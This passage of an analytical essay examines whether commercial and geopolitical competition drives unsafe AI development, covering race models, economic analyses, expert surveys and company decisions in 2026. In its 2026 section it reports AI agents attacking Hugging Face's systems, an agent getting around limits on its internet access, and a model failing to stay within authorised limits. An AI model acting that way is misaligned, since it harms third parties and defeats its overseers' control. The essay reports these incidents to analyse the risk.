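Industries have also abandoned profitable products. Chemical companies introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safer coolant for refrigerators, which had often used poisonous or flammable gases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence, and the industry fought further regulation for years.

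In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs the next year, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which later amendments turned into a full phase-out. Rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The ozone layer is now recovering slowly.

The Protocol worked by making the fourth premise false. Because every major producer had to cut back, none lost its market to a rival by doing so. It also restricted trade with countries that refused to join and helped poorer countries pay for alternatives. DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes, so once everyone had to switch, the profit motive supported the phase-out. When factories in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell after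 the Chinese government intervened.

CFCs were unusually easy to phase out because a few large companies made most of them, substitutes were affordable, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether the ban was working. Fossil fuels are far more valuable and harder to replace, and agreements to limit them have achieved much less. The CFC phase-out shows that competition for profit does not always prevent limits on a harmful technology, but advanced AI looks more like fossil fuels in the amount of money at stake and the number of industries that want to use it.

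### Is capitalism the cause, or any rivalry without a referee?

The Cold War and the ozone treaty together favour a rival explanation, that competition becomes dangerous whenever no common authority can make everyone stop. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies something close to this. Companies compete for sales and governments for security, but either may lose by holding back alone, without making the world any safer. Allan Dafoe similarly argues, in a 2015 article that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites, that individuals may be free to ignore the competition for a while, but economic and military rivalry still limits large-scale outcomes.

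Governments could solve the problem by taking over the AI companies if private ownership were the cause, but if the cause is rivalry, a takeover would only replace a race between companies with one between states. A comment on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* predicts that government laboratories would develop AI faster because they would have almost unlimited money. These laboratories might, however, have better security.

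Lovely largely accepts that capitalism is not the only possible cause. In an interview, the philosopher David Chalmers told him that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build machines with human-level intelligence. When a reader later made a similar objection, Lovely replied that he had tried to describe the world as it is, with private companies leading the development of AI. He also thinks companies have a stronger motive than governments, because they can profit directly from replacing workers, while governments have to worry about unrest and losing public support.

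There is a good case that markets speed up AI, though other forces could too. An investor who pays for a data centre can become rich if it succeeds, while an official who ordered the same spending would gain little personally. Markets also attract money from thousands of investors without anyone having to win a political argument first. China complicates the comparison, since its government guides and partly funds an AI industry that also competes for customers. The government's plans emphasise national strength as much as profit.

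Capitalism may also make it harder to create the missing authority. Companies that profit from a technology can spend some of their profits opposing rules for it, as the chemical industry did with CFCs. States can resist outside control too, but a company can also lobby the government that is supposed to regulate it. This is the strongest reason to treat capitalism as more than just another example of rivalry, because it can obstruct efforts to control the race as well as drive it.

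*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* proposes a remedy that would use the companies' own interests. It cites Adam Smith's complaint that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices, and suggests that governments could let AI companies make a similar agreement to slow down, which competition law would normally forbid. The agreement would need outside enforcement, because the more carefully the other companies kept it, the more one company could gain by breaking it. The paper also concedes that the companies might become dangerously powerful.

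O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety, and that building human-level AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth. They want to change the economy itself, and recommend limiting resource use, treating AI as common property, and favouring tools that people direct over systems that act by themselves.

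Their claim about training is doubtful. A company that wants to grow trains its model to do what customers will pay for, which does not necessarily give the model a goal of growth. Their proposals would weaken the commercial motive to hurry, but if only one country adopted them, its rivals could carry on, and it would share the risk with little say in what they built. A company that stopped alone would face the same problem.

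## Do competing developers take more risk?

Competition could make developers careless, because precautions take time, or more careful, because customers avoid products that harm them. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when each effect is stronger. No race to build superhuman AI has finished, so the models can't be tested against one, and much depends on whether their assumptions are realistic. The behavior of AI companies in 2026 provides some evidence, though motives other than competition could explain much of it.

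### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system avoids disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

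A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team also wins 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

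s = µ ÷ (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first advanced AI, where skipping precautions makes a team more likely to win but also makes disaster more likely. Safety runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of µ / (number of teams × enmity). Here µ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins, and enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

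Armstrong and colleagues give formulas and graphs but no worked figures. Their formulas produce these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity raise the risk, as one would expect, but surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, such a team's best choice is to set its safety at half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 1⅓, so its safety averages ⅔ and the risk is one in three.

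When every developer's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the rival could win by taking fewer precautions, and would prefer that gamble to losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

These patterns have exceptions. If µ is 4, skill matters more and cutting corners helps less, so the risk for two fully hostile teams falls to 8% when capabilities are private and 23% when they are public. Five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0% risk against 4.7%) when µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are private, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Public capabilities can also be safer than private ones when µ and enmity are both low.

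The danger in this model comes from the teams' belief that losing the race would be nearly as bad as a disaster. It does not come from limited liability or harm to outsiders, because every team suffers fully from a disaster. The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that precautions bring no commercial benefit. Real companies release a series of products, can learn from each other's accidents, and may sell more if their systems behave well.

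*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how much those assumptions matter. It analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model to several firms that compete for customers. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of making the model safer. The paper covers harms such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation. Customers can often notice these harms and change supplier, which they could not do after an extinction.

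### A desperate rival

Governments may race too, and they can sometimes wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. In the model, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the rivals. If they are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back until it catches up, which makes a close race riskier.

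If two rivals are very hostile and the trailing developer is nearly as capable as the leader, the trailing developer deploys early in the hope of winning. If it caught up, the shared risk would fall, because it could compete using a version it understood better. Hatz sums up the paper as showing "the particular dangers posed by closely matched competitors", but this is true only under some conditions.

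This is a problem for policies meant to keep a rival behind, such as export controls on chips, because a rival that is far behind may give up, but one that is slightly behind and desperate may take more risks. Policymakers would need to know how far behind the rival was and how much it feared losing, and would probably have to guess at both.

Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety techniques can raise the total risk. As an invented example, suppose a government can deploy a powerful weapon with a 20% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance, and chooses the weaker one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful weapon to 12%. If that persuades the government to deploy it, the risk rises from 5% to 12%. If they had cut it to 4%, the switch would have lowered the risk. This effect, known as risk compensation, arises only when governments are not already using the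 riskiest version. If bitter enemies would deploy that version anyway, any improvement in its safety lowers the risk.

### Falling behind in an experiment

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race that lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

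The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, they found that an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by a factor of about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this effect was statistically weak and only just passed the usual test in one version of the analysis.

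The findings fit the idea of a desperate rival, but the researchers had not predicted them, so they need a new test. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show that people would have been more careful without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

### How much faster does a race go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the effect of competition with a model in which three companies decide how much computing power to use to make their AI systems more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint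 interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

Gan separates two reasons that companies hurry. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Without the prize, a company would accept another month's delay if that lowered the accumulated danger by more than 0.75%. In the main scenario, a month's delay lowers it by 8.3%, so companies would slow down if there were no prize.

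The size of the prize effect is partly built into the model. Gan assumed how fast the companies race, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they chose that speed. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate. If that chance were below about 12%, the companies would go at full speed even without a contest. The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule also depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

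The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. When one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so acting alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone. If every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. This is consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge is dangerous, because knowing that a rival is close gives a company a reason to hurry, while sharing discoveries removes the lead it could gain. Real companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

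### Would slowing down make people safer?

Gan finds that delay is valuable mainly because safety research continues in the meantime. In the main scenario, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Without the research, a slower race would expose people to dangerous systems for longer. Growth economists have considered a broader version of this problem, in which delay also means giving up higher living standards.

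Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the simplest version of the problem, AI raises consumption by a fraction g every year and has a probability δ of killing everyone. The society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ δ

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual existential risk, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. Using AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption, against an expected loss of 6% (1% × 6), so it is worth the risk. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

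The total risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be 33%. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, as another standard formula assumes, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, they should never start.

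These calculations assume that people know the annual risk and that one authority can stop everyone. They also leave out future generations, and counting their loss would lower the acceptable risk. Cures for fatal diseases would raise it for people alive now, since AI would then save lives as well as endanger them. Small technical details can also change the results. An online extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, was later corrected for a coding error, and the new results showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases the original results had missed.

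Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth can lower the total risk, even if it raises the risk for a while. One reason is that humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage of technology. In a hypothetical stage with a 0.5% annual risk, the total risk is 39% if the stage lasts 100 years and 22% if it lasts 50. The other is that richer people value additional consumption less and the future more, so they would give up more consumption for safety. The annual risk might then rise with technology for a time and later fall.

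The first reason holds only if the danger comes from the time spent living with a technology. If each new invention adds its own risk, inventing twice as fast doubles the annual risk and leaves the total unchanged. The second reason depends on governments using wealth to improve safety. Companies in a race have little reason to do that, and no single authority decides for all of them. Faster general growth might still be good, but the argument only weakly supports a race in which dangerous AI systems arrive before the research needed to control them.

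### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that sets conditions for developing its models and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the most direct evidence that competition reduces caution, because the condition refers to rivals. The new policy also resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But a company that wanted to continue developing for other reasons could also blame its rivals, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is real.

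Six months later, companies paused some of their work without waiting for an agreement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused much of the remaining work on its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

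These decisions to pause are evidence against the strict claim that competition forces companies to do whatever is profitable. However, they do not show that companies would give up much for public safety. Incidents explain the timing at least as well as competition does, since the pauses followed failures the companies could no longer ignore. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can expose its developer to lawsuits, and California has already sued OpenAI. Business customers are unlikely to want a model that exceeds its instructions. Companies might also hope that a voluntary pause would discourage lawmakers from imposing a longer one.

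OpenAI's first pause could have lasted only two weeks because of competition, or because the company fixed the problem quickly. A better test of competition's effect would be whether a company kept a profitable model off the market after a rival had released a stronger one, especially if no one had yet been hurt.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an appeal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and seek cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that. Each company committed on its own to the measure that need not put it behind competitors, and left slower development to a joint agreement. Competitive pressure would produce this result, but so could competition law, which normally forbids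 such agreements. The appeal may also have been good for Anthropic's reputation.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not address the speed of development. Because they signed together, none of the six had to accept the audits while the others avoided them. That suggests competition was an obstacle, but a wish to avoid stricter regulation or repair their reputations would also explain the signatures.

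In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. This follows almost directly from how the model is built. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the amount in the main scenario, would lower the modelled chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. The audits could still help if they found faults the companies had missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before the accord, found limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work over the long term. It also noted that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

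An agreement among American companies also leaves out foreign rivals. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the United States could lose such a race to China, that the race could start a war, or that both countries could lose control of what they built. The paper also argues that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence. If that is right, an American rush to build it could prompt China to compete.

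### How experts rate the pressure to compete

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, including competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. Competitive pressure scored 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, level with the other two highest-rated risks, which were dangerous AI capabilities and the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks.

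The experts gave competitive pressure a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and a 7% chance if they took practical and affordable precautions. The chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may therefore have thought competition relatively easy to restrain, but the questions did not specify the precautions, and the experts probably imagined different ones.

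A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so 16.6% is not an estimate of extinction risk. The categories also overlap, since a weapon made with a hastily released model could count under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, which may have raised the figures. They answered between September and November 2025, before Anthropic changed its policy and before any of the 2026 pauses.
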